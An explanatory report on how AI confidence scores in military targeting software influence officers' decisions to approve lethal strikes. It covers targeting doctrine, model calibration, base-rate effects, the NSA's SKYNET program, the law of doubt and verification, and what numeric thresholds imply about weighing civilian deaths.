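# How machine confidence scores affect human decisions to approve lethal strikes

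## How targets are approved and where a confidence score enters

Armed forces use software to search drone video, satellite images, phone records and other intelligence for people and objects they may want to attack. Some of these programs attach a number to each result. A vehicle appears on a screen inside a coloured outline with "0.91" beside it, or a name appears on a list next to a percentage for how likely that person is to belong to an armed group. An officer then has to decide whether to approve a strike, and this report examines how the number affects that decision.

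A confidence score is a number that a model attaches to its own output. It looks like a probability, but it is one only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Commanders or programmers can set a threshold, the score at or above which they treat a case as a target. If the threshold is 80, the officer never sees a name scored 79, and a name scored 81 looks much like every other name on the list. If the person scored 81 is a civilian with no part in the war, the software has produced a false positive, meaning that it has wrongly marked a person or object as a target.

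### From detection to assessment

The American manual on targeting, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), describes two tracks. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about in advance and put on lists. Dynamic targeting covers targets that emerge during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period, and has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Other armed forces divide the process differently. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condense several national doctrines into four phases in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. They add that in practice the phases repeat and sometimes happen at the same time.

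The first step is detection, in which a drone camera or radar receiver picks something up and staff decide whether it deserves more attention. A confidence score at this stage refers to the type of object. An image-recognition model draws a box round a shape and outputs a score for "truck" or "missile launcher", and the person looking at it is more likely to be a sensor operator or an imagery analyst than a commander. The Joint Chiefs allow "unknown" as an outcome of this step, in which case the search continues. A single threshold can't produce that outcome, so every doubtful shape is classed as a target or as nothing unless the designers add a middle band.

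The next step is positive identification, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff define as identification from observing and analysing a target's characteristics. They list visual recognition, electronic signals and friend-or-foe systems among the means. The definition contains no percentage. It also fits a tank better than a person in ordinary clothes, because a camera cannot show that the person belongs to an armed group. Software can compare a person's patterns of calls, contacts and movement with those of known members and output a membership score. Another kind of score concerns whether two records match, for example whether the face in a video is the face in a passport photograph, or whether a phone belongs to a named man.

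Reading these scores falls naturally to intelligence analysts, who have to keep track of what each one measures. A near-certain match between a phone and a name doesn't show whether the man is a fighter. Suppose a strike on a house depends on three scores: 0.9 that the man is a member of an armed group, 0.9 that the phone is his, and 0.9 that the phone is in the house. If each score is a true probability and the errors are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. An officer who sees only the first score will think the case is stronger than it is.

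This is why it matters to corroborate a target with evidence that does not come from the model that proposed it. An analyst who checks a name by rereading the same phone records that produced the score adds very little. American doctrine allows intelligence agencies to review targets that the commander thinks staff may have mischaracterised. This review, called vetting, is optional, and the Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every target because the agencies lack the capacity. The commander keeps the authority to strike even after an unfavourable review. If software proposes more targets and the agencies' capacity does not grow, they can vet only a smaller share of those targets.

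The next step, which the manual calls validation, includes legal review. A board or similar body checks each candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that say when troops may use force), with advice from a military lawyer. The lawyer works from a target folder, an electronic file of intelligence, planning and legal information. A membership score can be part of the evidence in the folder, but no machine number can settle whether a person is a lawful target, and the lawyer may not know what produced the score. *Testing the Limits* (2026), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, lists validation among the tasks that decision-support tools already help with, along with selecting, identifying and ranking targets.

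Trained staff also estimate how many civilians the strike can be expected to kill or injure. Unlike a high membership score, a high estimate is a reason against the strike. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and the commander weighs the estimate. When the expected harm exceeds criteria for the region, the case goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President, so the estimate can affect who decides as well as what they decide. The Joint Chiefs of Staff nevertheless rule out settling such a case "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process".

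Software is starting to be used at this step too. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes Palantir's Target Workbench, a program for the staff who prepare targets, with optional AI tools that search large amounts of unsorted data for signs of civilians at risk. These tools could save lives if they find a family that nobody had recorded. Dorsey (2025) is more worried, arguing in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* that over-reliance on computational models can displace the contextual judgment that a lawful proportionality decision needs, and may make civilian harm seem normal.

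Military planners used numbers in targeting long before machine learning. They calculate the probability that a given bomb will do a given amount of damage, using models of weapons effects backed by a large body of data. Scores about people have weaker support. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that few tactical or operational models have ever been adequately validated unless they rest on physics. It calls for extra scrutiny of any prediction that lacks well-understood physical laws and directly applicable data. A screen can display the chance that a bomb destroys a wall and the chance that a stranger belongs to a militia as two percentages, with no indication that engineers have tested the first kind of estimate far more thoroughly.

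Planned targets are then approved by the joint force commander, who runs the whole operation, or by an officer to whom the commander has delegated the task. By then staff have condensed each target's folder into a brief for the planners, and the commander normally hears a summary of the resulting plan. A confidence score that an analyst saw earlier may have been left out by this stage, or may appear without the data behind it. Either way, it has already helped determine which targets got this far. An experiment that shows volunteers a score and asks them for a decision measures the score's effect on that decision, but not its earlier effect on which targets are put forward.

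Dynamic targets leave less time for approval. The Joint Chiefs note that an aircraft carrying both sensors and weapons may find and identify a target almost at once, then go through a much shorter approval process. In that case, one crew may see the confidence score for the object, judge the identification and fire. The manual also allows a commander to accept more risk to civilians in order to act faster when the target is a weapon of mass destruction in a major operation.

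The first assessment after a strike confirms whether the weapon hit and estimates the damage. A machine score at this stage might be the probability that the target no longer works. Later assessment covers harm to civilians and whether to attack again. When the original score was about a person, a photograph of a destroyed house can confirm the hit but not who the dead man was. Unless somebody investigates who he was, nobody learns whether the score of 91 was right.

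### Software that advises and weapons that select

Every piece of software in these steps so far is a decision-support system, which recommends or ranks options while a human formally decides. An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It need not contain any AI, and some people count landmines as autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun say the two differ mainly in when they are used and how they cause harm. Autonomous weapons operate only during a mission, whereas decision-support systems can be used in almost any phase. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a bus may hit it, but the same error by a decision-support system can kill people only if a person acts on it.

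Military decision-support tools include those that flag information, forecast enemy movements or recommend an action. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) separates systems that process intelligence from systems that nominate targets, which helps in interpreting a score. A score of 0.91 that an object is a truck leaves open whether to strike it. But when 0.91 appears beside a nominated target, the officer may read it as the strength of the case for striking, and the score may not measure that.

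Military leaders emphasise the human's role in these decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, opens a report on these systems with that quote. The statement may well describe formal authority accurately, but it does not settle how much of the deciding the human does. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a person who over-relies on the software can become a passive approver of its recommendations, which starts to make the two kinds of system harder to tell apart. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) are wary of the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens the human role, when in many cases it appears to diminish it.

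Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, or to hand it too much of one's thinking, even against contradictory evidence. An officer who adopts the machine's answer in place of her own is deferring to it, which is sensible if the machine identifies trucks better than she does. Deference becomes automation bias when she follows the advice more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting machine advice more than its accuracy warrants, as somebody might after seeing the machine make one bad mistake. Agreement rates alone therefore can't establish either error. An officer who approves 95 of 100 recommendations could be careless or could be working with a very good system, and an investigator can't tell which without knowing how often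 the system is right.

Moral distance, a weakened sense that one is personally killing a particular human being, is a separate matter. An officer could weigh a score correctly and still feel that the software or the procedure had made the choice.

### Control and judgment

Governments have argued for years about what to require of the human, mostly with autonomous weapons in mind. "Meaningful human control" is the more demanding of the two main candidates. In its November statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called on states to preserve such control over the use of force. States have not agreed on a definition, but the ICRC's objection to autonomous weapons suggests what control would involve. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC objects that users will probably not know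 who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. A person in control would know those things and could still stop the attack.

The United States instead uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a Department of Defense directive that binds the American armed forces, requires designers to build such weapons so that the people who command and operate them can apply that judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the department had kept the 2012 wording without resolving its ambiguity. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) also notes the lack of a clear definition. It reports that a Senate committee draft from June 2026 would specify human supervision, a means of intervening or stopping the system, and records of the data and logic behind target selection.

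"Judgment" and "control" differ when a person decides well but does not operate the machine. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots launching from an aircraft carrier, who are told to keep their hands off the stick because the flight computer handles the launch more safely than they do. The pilot remains responsible without exercising direct control. The example strongly supports preferring "judgment" to "control", since a rule that put the pilot's hand back on the stick would cause crashes. It applies only partly to targeting. Everyone on deck can see whether a launch succeeded, and engineers can correct the computer accordingly, but people may never find out whether a man killed in a strike belonged to a militia.

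The disagreement has reached the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. A November 2024 draft, summarised in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, combined the two ideas as "human control and judgement". According to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), the American delegation rejected "human control" at a 2026 session and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", which many delegations found too weak. The expert group adopted a report by consensus in September. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that in November the member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

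Much of this does not fit a program that puts a score beside a name. The Department of Defense excludes from its directive any autonomous or semi-autonomous system that is not a weapon system, which on a plain reading leaves out software that only ranks people for an officer to consider. Under the department's general ethical principles for AI, personnel should still exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", but that wording is no more precise. A more practical test is whether the reviewer has the time, information and authority to reach a different answer from the machine. A review that meets this test should count as meaningful human judgment. An officer with twenty seconds, a score and no access to the underlying records would fail it, whatever her formal authority.

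That still leaves open how people behave when they see a score. Do they defer to it more than its accuracy warrants? Does it change how responsible they feel for the killing? Does the level of certainty they require before approving a strike shift over weeks of use, whether or not anyone has ordered a change?

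## What a confidence score says and does not say

How much an officer should rely on a score, and therefore whether they rely on it too much, depends on how the model computes it, how engineers have tested it, and whether the place where the officer uses it resembles the place where the engineers tested it.

### How a model produces a score

An image-recognition model computes a raw number, called a logit, for each type of object on its list. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these numbers into shares that add up to 1 by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each number and dividing each result by the total. Suppose the raw numbers are 4 for "truck", 1.5 for "bus" and 0 for "missile launcher". The powers are 54.6, 4.5 and 1, their total is 60.1, and the shares are 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The screen shows "truck 0.91", which the model calculates without looking up how often it has been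 right about similar trucks.

The calculation does not ensure that answers scored 0.91 are right 91% of the time. If all the raw numbers were twice as large, the top label would still be "truck", but its score would be 0.99. Because the scores for truck, bus and launcher must add up to 1, a tractor, which is not on the list, is still scored as those three, and one of the scores may be high.

Training can push confidence scores up, because a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can reduce its training error further by raising its scores (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 2017). *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes a program that judged whether a picture contained a vehicle. Its scores were too close to 0 and 1 and had to be moved towards the middle to match the real outcomes.

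### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

A model is calibrated if P(correct | score = p) = p for every score p, so of 100 objects scored 0.8, it should identify about 80 correctly. Engineers can't check a score of 0.8 against a single truck, so they need many cases with known answers. Few of those cases will have the same score, so engineers sort them into bins, such as all scores between 0.8 and 0.9. They then plot the share of correct answers in each bin against the bin's average score to make a reliability diagram. The points lie on the diagonal if the model is calibrated and below it if the model is overconfident.

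Here is an invented test on 1,000 pictures of vehicles:

| Scores in the bin | Cases | Average score | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 200 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The usual summary, expected calibration error, averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases: 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest single gap, here 0.16. If the threshold is 0.9, the approving officer sees only cases from the worst bin, so the relevant figure is 0.16.

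Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) note in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that the results of these measures can depend on how the tester draws the bins and are sensitive to small test sets. Calibration is also only an average. In cases it scores at 0.9, a model could be right 97% of the time in open desert and 70% of the time in towns, and still look well calibrated overall if three quarters of the test pictures came from the desert.

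A more accurate model can have less reliable confidence scores. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network of a 1990s design with a 110-layer one on the same set of small photographs. The 110-layer network was right more often, but its average score was well above its accuracy, while the 5-layer network's scores roughly matched its accuracy.

A model can also be calibrated but useless. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model is calibrated if it always outputs the base rate, which is the share of the population that belongs to the category sought. If 2% of a city's residents are fighters, a program that gives every resident a score of 0.02 is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone find a fighter. A program that labels every resident a civilian is 98% accurate but can't help find one either.

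A model's scores can rank cases correctly and still be wrong as probabilities. Suppose a model gives every fighter a score of 0.99 and every civilian 0.98. A threshold of 0.985 would separate the two groups without a mistake, but an officer who reads a civilian's 0.98 as a probability will think that person is almost certainly a fighter.

### Scores in new conditions

A calibration test supports a score only in conditions like those of the test. A well-known military example is an experimental American target-recognition program that Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described in December 2021 (Defense One, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*). The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor looking for several missiles from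 almost directly overhead. Simpson said it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although "it was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

If 90% was the average score, the gap was about 65 percentage points, compared with 12 in the invented test above. Simpson's words could also mean that the program was confident in nine cases out of ten, which would also be severe overconfidence. The figures come from a general's spoken summary that didn't include the number of images or trials, so they show only roughly how large the problem was. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so his account doesn't show which change caused the poor performance. Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on such programs. Better data may be hard to get, since pictures of pedestrians are much easier to collect than pictures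 of Chinese or Russian missiles, as Defense One points out.

Lehmann and colleagues ran a larger and better documented test on civilian satellite and aerial pictures. They had 16 pretrained image models classify scenes with and without simulated cloud. Average accuracy fell from 0.84 on clear pictures to 0.34 under the middle grade of cloud and 0.15 under the heaviest. Almost every model became overconfident, and more so as the cloud thickened. Motion blur did less harm, with accuracy still at 0.47 in the worst grade. Simulated cloud only approximates real cloud, and these models were not built for targeting.

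Even so, one result from Lehmann and colleagues bears on a possible safeguard for targeting, which is to have people check the cases with low scores. They set aside the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence and measured accuracy on the rest. As the cloud thickened, the benefit of doing this fell to zero, because confidence no longer separated wrong answers from right ones. In those conditions, an army that sent only low-scoring targets to its best analysts could expect them to find no more errors than if it had picked the same number of targets at random.

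*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) notes that radar detectors, too, tend to become overconfident when echoes differ from those in training, and may give high confidence to the wrong class.

The pattern that Guo and colleagues found in 2017 does not hold for every model. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families of networks were highly accurate and well calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current image models kept their calibration far better than older ones when conditions changed, and that some stayed underconfident even under severe change. Roschewitz and colleagues studied real changes, such as new hospital scanners and new locations, across eight tasks. They found that classifiers adapted from foundation models, which are large models pretrained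 on broad data, were consistently better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch. But measures that improved calibration in new conditions often made it worse in familiar ones.

In tests by Lehmann and colleagues, however, models pretrained on satellite and aerial imagery became more overconfident than models pretrained on ordinary photographs, the opposite of what a buyer might expect. They also checked 152 papers that introduced models for this kind of imagery, and none reported a calibration measure. General claims about how well modern models are calibrated are therefore a poor substitute for testing the particular model on the particular sensor. Underconfidence can also be dangerous. If a program that looks for civilians outputs 0.3 for houses where families are present 60% of the time, a planner who trusts the number will underestimate the danger to those families.

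A change of country can affect a model as much as a change of weather. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software trained to find flooded buildings in overhead pictures of Houston, which might not work on the different landscapes of Russia or Germany. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, applies the example to war in a 2026 policy paper. It argues that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment will produce confident and wrong outputs in another, and that nobody can rely on operators to catch them in real time. Given the results for newer image models, it is more accurate to say that the algorithm may produce such outputs. That possibility is enough to justify a new test before each new theatre, but the test needs confirmed local cases, which a force may not have in the first weeks of a war.

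### Confidence written by a language model

Some proposed systems would attach confidence scores to conclusions rather than to objects in an image. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a hypothetical case in which AI agents combine intercepted communications, satellite images and social media posts, then give analysts a ranked list of targets with confidence levels and sources.

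If such agents run on language models, the confidence level may be just text. A language model writes "90% confident" as it writes any other phrase, by choosing likely next words, and it need not have calculated how likely it is to be right. The probabilities it does compute are for words rather than meanings, so it might split its probability between "truck" and "lorry" even though both answers mean the same thing.

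Testers can check the model's scores the same way they check an image model's, by collecting the answers in which it wrote "90%" and counting how many were right. Results for image classifiers can't replace that count, because the model produces its number in a different way. A single score for all the evidence also hides which part was weak. If the intercepted call and the social media post both come from one rumour, the agents may treat that rumour as two sources.

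### The base rate

A model that does well in testing can still flag many civilians, because most people are not fighters. In a territory of 1,000,000 people, 20,000 of them fighters, a model that flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of everyone else would list 18,000 fighters and 9,800 others. About 65% of the 27,800 people on the list would be fighters, and the rest would be false positives.

To get the share of real fighters up to about 90%, the model would have to flag only 0.2% of the others. The share falls steeply if fighters are rarer than the planners think:

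| Fighters per million | Share of others flagged | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Fighters as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% |
| 20,000 | 0.2% | 18,000 | 1,960 | 90% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 1,800 | 9,980 | 15% |
| 2,000 | 0.2% | 1,800 | 1,996 | 47% |

If b is the base rate of fighters, t the share of fighters flagged and f the share of non-fighters flagged, then by Bayes' rule the chance that a flagged person is a fighter is bt ÷ (bt + (1 − b)f).

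A properly calibrated score accounts for the base rate, but only that of the population on which engineers calibrated it. Suppose they tested the model on a balanced set, half fighters and half civilians. If it still flagged 90% of fighters and 1% of civilians, about 99% of the people it flagged would be fighters. The engineers could honestly report that figure, but for the same model it would drop to 65% in the territory described above and 15% in one with a smaller share of fighters.

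The example also shows that "error rate" is dangerously ambiguous. The model in the first row classifies 98.8% of the population correctly and wrongly flags 1% of civilians, but 35% of the people on its list are there by mistake. An officer deciding about someone on the list needs the 35% figure. The same care is necessary with the 10% misidentification rate reported for Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected militants in Gaza, which Noah Sylvia discusses in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*.

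Checking the list against a second source can remove many of the civilians from it, if that source is truly independent. If the second source confirmed 80% of the fighters and wrongly confirmed 10% of the civilians, 14,400 fighters and 980 civilians would remain of the 27,800 people on the list. The share of fighters would rise from 65% to about 94%. This improvement could disappear if the second source draws on the same phone records as the model.

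### SKYNET

Real figures for such a search are rarely public. An exception is SKYNET, an attempt by the US National Security Agency (NSA) to find couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders using phone records from Pakistan. The Intercept (2015) reported on NSA slides about it that Edward Snowden had leaked. The NSA started with about 55 million phone identifiers and searched for phones whose travel and calling patterns resembled those of known couriers.

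The NSA slide presentation *SKYNET* describes the test. The analysts had seven known courier phones. They held out one at a time, trained a model to tell the other six from a random sample of Pakistani phones, and checked whether it could find the one held out. They assumed that none of the 100,000 random phones belonged to a courier. With the threshold set so that the model missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of the other phones. That rate fell to 0.008% after the analysts added phone numbers from intelligence reports containing the word "courier" to the training data.

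Among 55 million phones, a false positive rate of 0.18% would produce 99,000 false positives, and a rate of 0.008% would produce 4,400. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* also gives the 99,000 figure. The slides do not give the true number of couriers. If there were 100, the better model would flag about 4,450 phones, of which 50, or roughly one in 89, would belong to couriers.

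The lower rate is also an uncertain estimate because it rests on so few phones. In a sample of 100,000, 0.008% is eight phones, and missing half of the seven known couriers means missing three or four. Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told Ars Technica that a flaw in the training made the results scientifically unsound. Of the 500 phones that the NSA's model scored highest, 21 were already under surveillance, when analysts would have expected fewer than one by chance. This is decent evidence that the model ranked phones better than a random draw, at least by the agency's own idea of who was worth watching. It doesn't establish that the 21 phones belonged to couriers, and the other 479 remain unexplained.

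The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), a copy of the slides dated June 2012, includes a page on the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. The NSA thought it probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whom it labelled a member of al-Qaeda. Ars Technica called him the highest-rated target of the whole program, but the slide compares only phones that had travelled to those two cities. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden and other al-Qaeda leaders as part of his job, and he "absolutely" denied being a member. He already had a watch-list number, so the label apparently came from an earlier file, not from the score.

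No published evidence shows that a strike rested on SKYNET's scores. Ars Technica suggested that the program might have led to the deaths of innocent people, but the slides describe their results as preliminary, and the NSA declined to tell The Intercept how it used them. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls and locations rather than their content. Phone records therefore probably contributed to some strikes, but his statement doesn't show whether SKYNET did. An intelligence agency may also prefer to follow a courier, who can lead it to his superiors. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* says analysts and commanders more likely used such analysis as one source among several.

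### Resemblance, membership and lawful attack

Zaidan's case shows the difference between three claims that readers can confuse when they see a single percentage: that a person resembles known members of a group, that he is a member, and that an armed force may lawfully attack him now. SKYNET measured resemblance, and its result for Zaidan may have been correct on that point, since a reporter who travels to meet militants can easily have the same travel and calling patterns as a courier.

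Inferring membership from resemblance requires a base rate and a test on people whose membership has been established by other means. The second requirement is hard to meet. If the "known members" in the test are people whom analysts had earlier labelled as members, a calibrated 0.9 means that analysts would have applied the label in about 90% of such cases. Any mistakes in the old labels carry over into the new scores, and the reliability diagram will not show them. Sylvia expects targeting models to produce outputs such as "X model identified X militant with a certainty of X%". He argues that the analyst and the commander must understand how the model arrived at the target and the certainty, and that other kinds of intelligence should corroborate the identification, preferably even when the figure is close to 100%.

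Membership still does not settle whether an attack is lawful. Just Security explains that being a "terrorist" or belonging to a suspect network, the kind of result SKYNET produced, is not enough to make a person targetable. A civilian loses protection by taking a direct part in hostilities. That depends largely on what he does, which is hard to establish from phone records that mostly show whom he knows and where he goes. Whether an attack is lawful can also change within minutes while the score stays the same, since a man with a well-calibrated membership score of 0.95 may have surrendered or may be standing in a crowded clinic.

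## How certain one must be before killing: law and decision theory

Even if a score of 0.95 is a true probability, the officer who sees it still has to know whether that is high enough to approve a strike. A program that filters a list of names needs a numerical cutoff, but treaties and military manuals express the standard in words such as "doubt" and "feasible".

### The rules on doubt and verification

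The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it, but not the United States or Israel. Under Article 50(1), if there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) sets a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. When attackers doubt whether such an object is contributing to military action, they must presume that it is not.

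Article 57 requires those who plan an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. An officer in doubt therefore can't just compare the confidence score with a threshold. If another hour of drone footage is available and might resolve the doubt, she has to get it before deciding.

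The treaty does not specify how much doubt rules out an attack. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, trace this gap to the conference that drafted the treaty. Delegates rejected an Australian proposal to presume that a person was a civilian until the contrary was established. They also rejected a Belgian and British proposal to end the presumption once there were reasonable grounds to think the person was about to commit a hostile act.

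*Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*, by the legal scholar Adil Haque in Just Security, compares how governments have since interpreted the rule. The Netherlands gives a person the benefit of any uncertainty, and Spain takes a similar view. France and the United Kingdom count only "substantial doubt", and even that does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. The ICRC uses a sliding scale, on which even slight doubt may rule out an attack if the target has little military value and a mistake would do great harm to civilians, but only grave doubt would if the target has great military value and a mistake would do civilians little harm. Many military lawyers instead ask whether the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hold back.

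The Dutch version, read literally, would forbid any strike with a confidence score below 100%. Schmitt and Schauss reject such readings because states have always attacked some targets without being certain.

Haque applies the rules to a strike in Mosul, Iraq, on 21 September 2015, in which an international coalition destroyed the homes of the Razzo family and killed four people. Intelligence reports had linked a neighbouring building to the Islamic State group. Drones had filmed the homes for a total of 95 minutes over three days. The footage showed unarmed men opening a gate for cars, and no women or children. Coalition staff took this as a sign of "access control", and the coalition later concluded that the strike had been lawful. Haque thinks the strike violated the rule on doubt under any plausible reading, but says he can't be sure because parts of the coalition's report are redacted.

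He objects that the sight of men opening a gate fits a family home as well as it fits a militia's safe house. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds that the people are fighters by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the evidence is if they are fighters than if they are civilians. Suppose a camera would show men at the gate on 80% of afternoons whether the people were fighters or civilians. The ratio is then 1, and a 30% probability of fighters stays at 30% however many hours of such footage the analysts watch. To verify a target, they have to look for something that would be unlikely if the people inside were civilians.

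### American standards

Since 2023 the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual has required commanders to presume that a person is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The department had previously denied that the law contained any presumption of civilian status, and *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a note in an American law journal, describes the change. Commanders may still attack "even if they have some doubt", provided they act in good faith, take feasible precautions to verify the target and try to reduce the risk to civilians.

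The Defense Department sets no "fixed standard of evidence or proof". What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the danger to civilians if the decision is wrong, the danger to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. Speculation is not enough, so a commander may not attack a man merely because he is of military age. In *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, Voss (2023) thought the changes were significant but created confusion about how to carry them out.

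Two other American phrases sound more exact, but neither comes with a percentage. Rules of engagement in Iraq required "positive identification", defined as "reasonable certainty" that the target was a legitimate military target. In 2013 the White House set a standard of "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes outside the United States and away from active battlefields. One officer could take "reasonable certainty" to mean 70% and another 95%, and both could sincerely report that the target met the standard. Schmitt and Schauss warn against treating either phrase as a general legal requirement, since governments can adopt stricter standards as policy.

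What counts as feasible verification also depends on who is available to do it. Human Rights Watch (2026) criticised Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for removing senior military lawyers and abolishing the "civilian environment teams" that helped limit harm to civilians. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon may partly restore its civilian-protection programme. These changes did not alter the wording of the rule on doubt, but officers with fewer people to consult have fewer ways to resolve their doubts.

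### Whether the law should set a number

Military lawyers argued about the 2023 revision in a series of posts on the law-of-war blog Articles of War. In one of them, *2023 DOD Manual Revision* (2023), Brian Cox, a retired US Army lawyer, objected that the department had created a presumption without saying how much information overcomes it. He argued that a lawyer can't usefully tell a commander to presume that a man is a civilian without being able to say what would justify deciding that he is not. Cox preferred to drop the presumption rather than adopt a percentage.

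Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, who teach law at West Point, made a different objection in the same Articles of War series. They think a presumption could make soldiers hesitate and belongs in a courtroom, where there is time to argue about burdens of proof. They also point out that the treaty's drafters deliberately replaced "presumed" with "considered" in the article on people. But Schmitt and Schauss cite a commentary in which conference participants wrote that the two words meant the same thing.

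Michael Schmitt supported the presumption in his own Articles of War post but opposed any fixed threshold, arguing that attackers may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable. He argues that a single threshold would be too strict for a missile launcher about to fire on a city and too lax for a low-ranking man asleep at home. Geoffrey Corn, as Schmitt and Schauss summarise, has proposed several levels of certainty borrowed from American law on police searches and courtroom proof. "Reasonable suspicion" would be enough for enemy soldiers and equipment, "probable cause" for objects that normally have a civilian use, and a preponderance of the evidence for civilians taking part in hostilities. For unconventional targets far from active fighting, he would require something like clear and convincing proof.

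These are good objections to using one threshold for every target, but someone must still choose thresholds. A program that hides every name scored below 80 applies a threshold whether or not the law contains one. *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) describes this choice for facial recognition, where a higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more of the people sought. Whoever sets the threshold must decide how much worse one of these errors is than the other.

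### What a threshold implies

Decision theory makes that judgment explicit. Let p be the probability that a man is a fighter, C the cost of wrongly killing a civilian and M the cost of wrongly sparing a fighter. In the simplest version, correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of striking is (1 − p)C, because the man is a civilian with probability 1 − p. The expected cost of holding fire is pM. Striking is the less costly choice when (1 − p)C < pM, which rearranges to:

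p > C ÷ (C + M)

If wrongly killing a civilian is nine times as bad as wrongly sparing a fighter, the threshold is 9 ÷ 10, or 90%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99%. Conversely, a threshold of t implies that wrongly killing a civilian is t ÷ (1 − t) times as bad as wrongly sparing a fighter.

| Threshold | Cost of wrongly killing a civilian, if wrongly sparing a fighter costs 1 |
|---|---|
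| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

Any numeric threshold therefore implies a relative weight for killing a civilian and letting a fighter escape, even if the person who set it never thought of it that way. A commander who lowers the threshold from 95% to 80% acts as if the harm of killing a civilian had fallen by almost four fifths relative to the harm of letting a fighter escape.

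With a threshold of 90% and calibrated scores, fewer than one in ten of the people on the list would be civilians, because most of them would score above 90%. The exchange rate is therefore not a forecast of how many civilians will die. If the model is overconfident, the real exchange rate is lower than the intended one. For example, if people scored at 90% are fighters only 80% of the time, an officer who means to apply a ratio of 9 to 1 will approve strikes that make sense only at 4 to 1 or less.

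The formula omits the option of waiting to check, which Article 57 requires where feasible. Suppose another day of surveillance would settle whether the man is a fighter, but a real fighter would have a 20% chance of escaping in the meantime. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.2pM, and striking at once is better only if p exceeds C ÷ (C + 0.2M). If C is nine times M, the threshold rises from 90% to about 98%, so a man scored 95% would meet the original threshold but not the new one.

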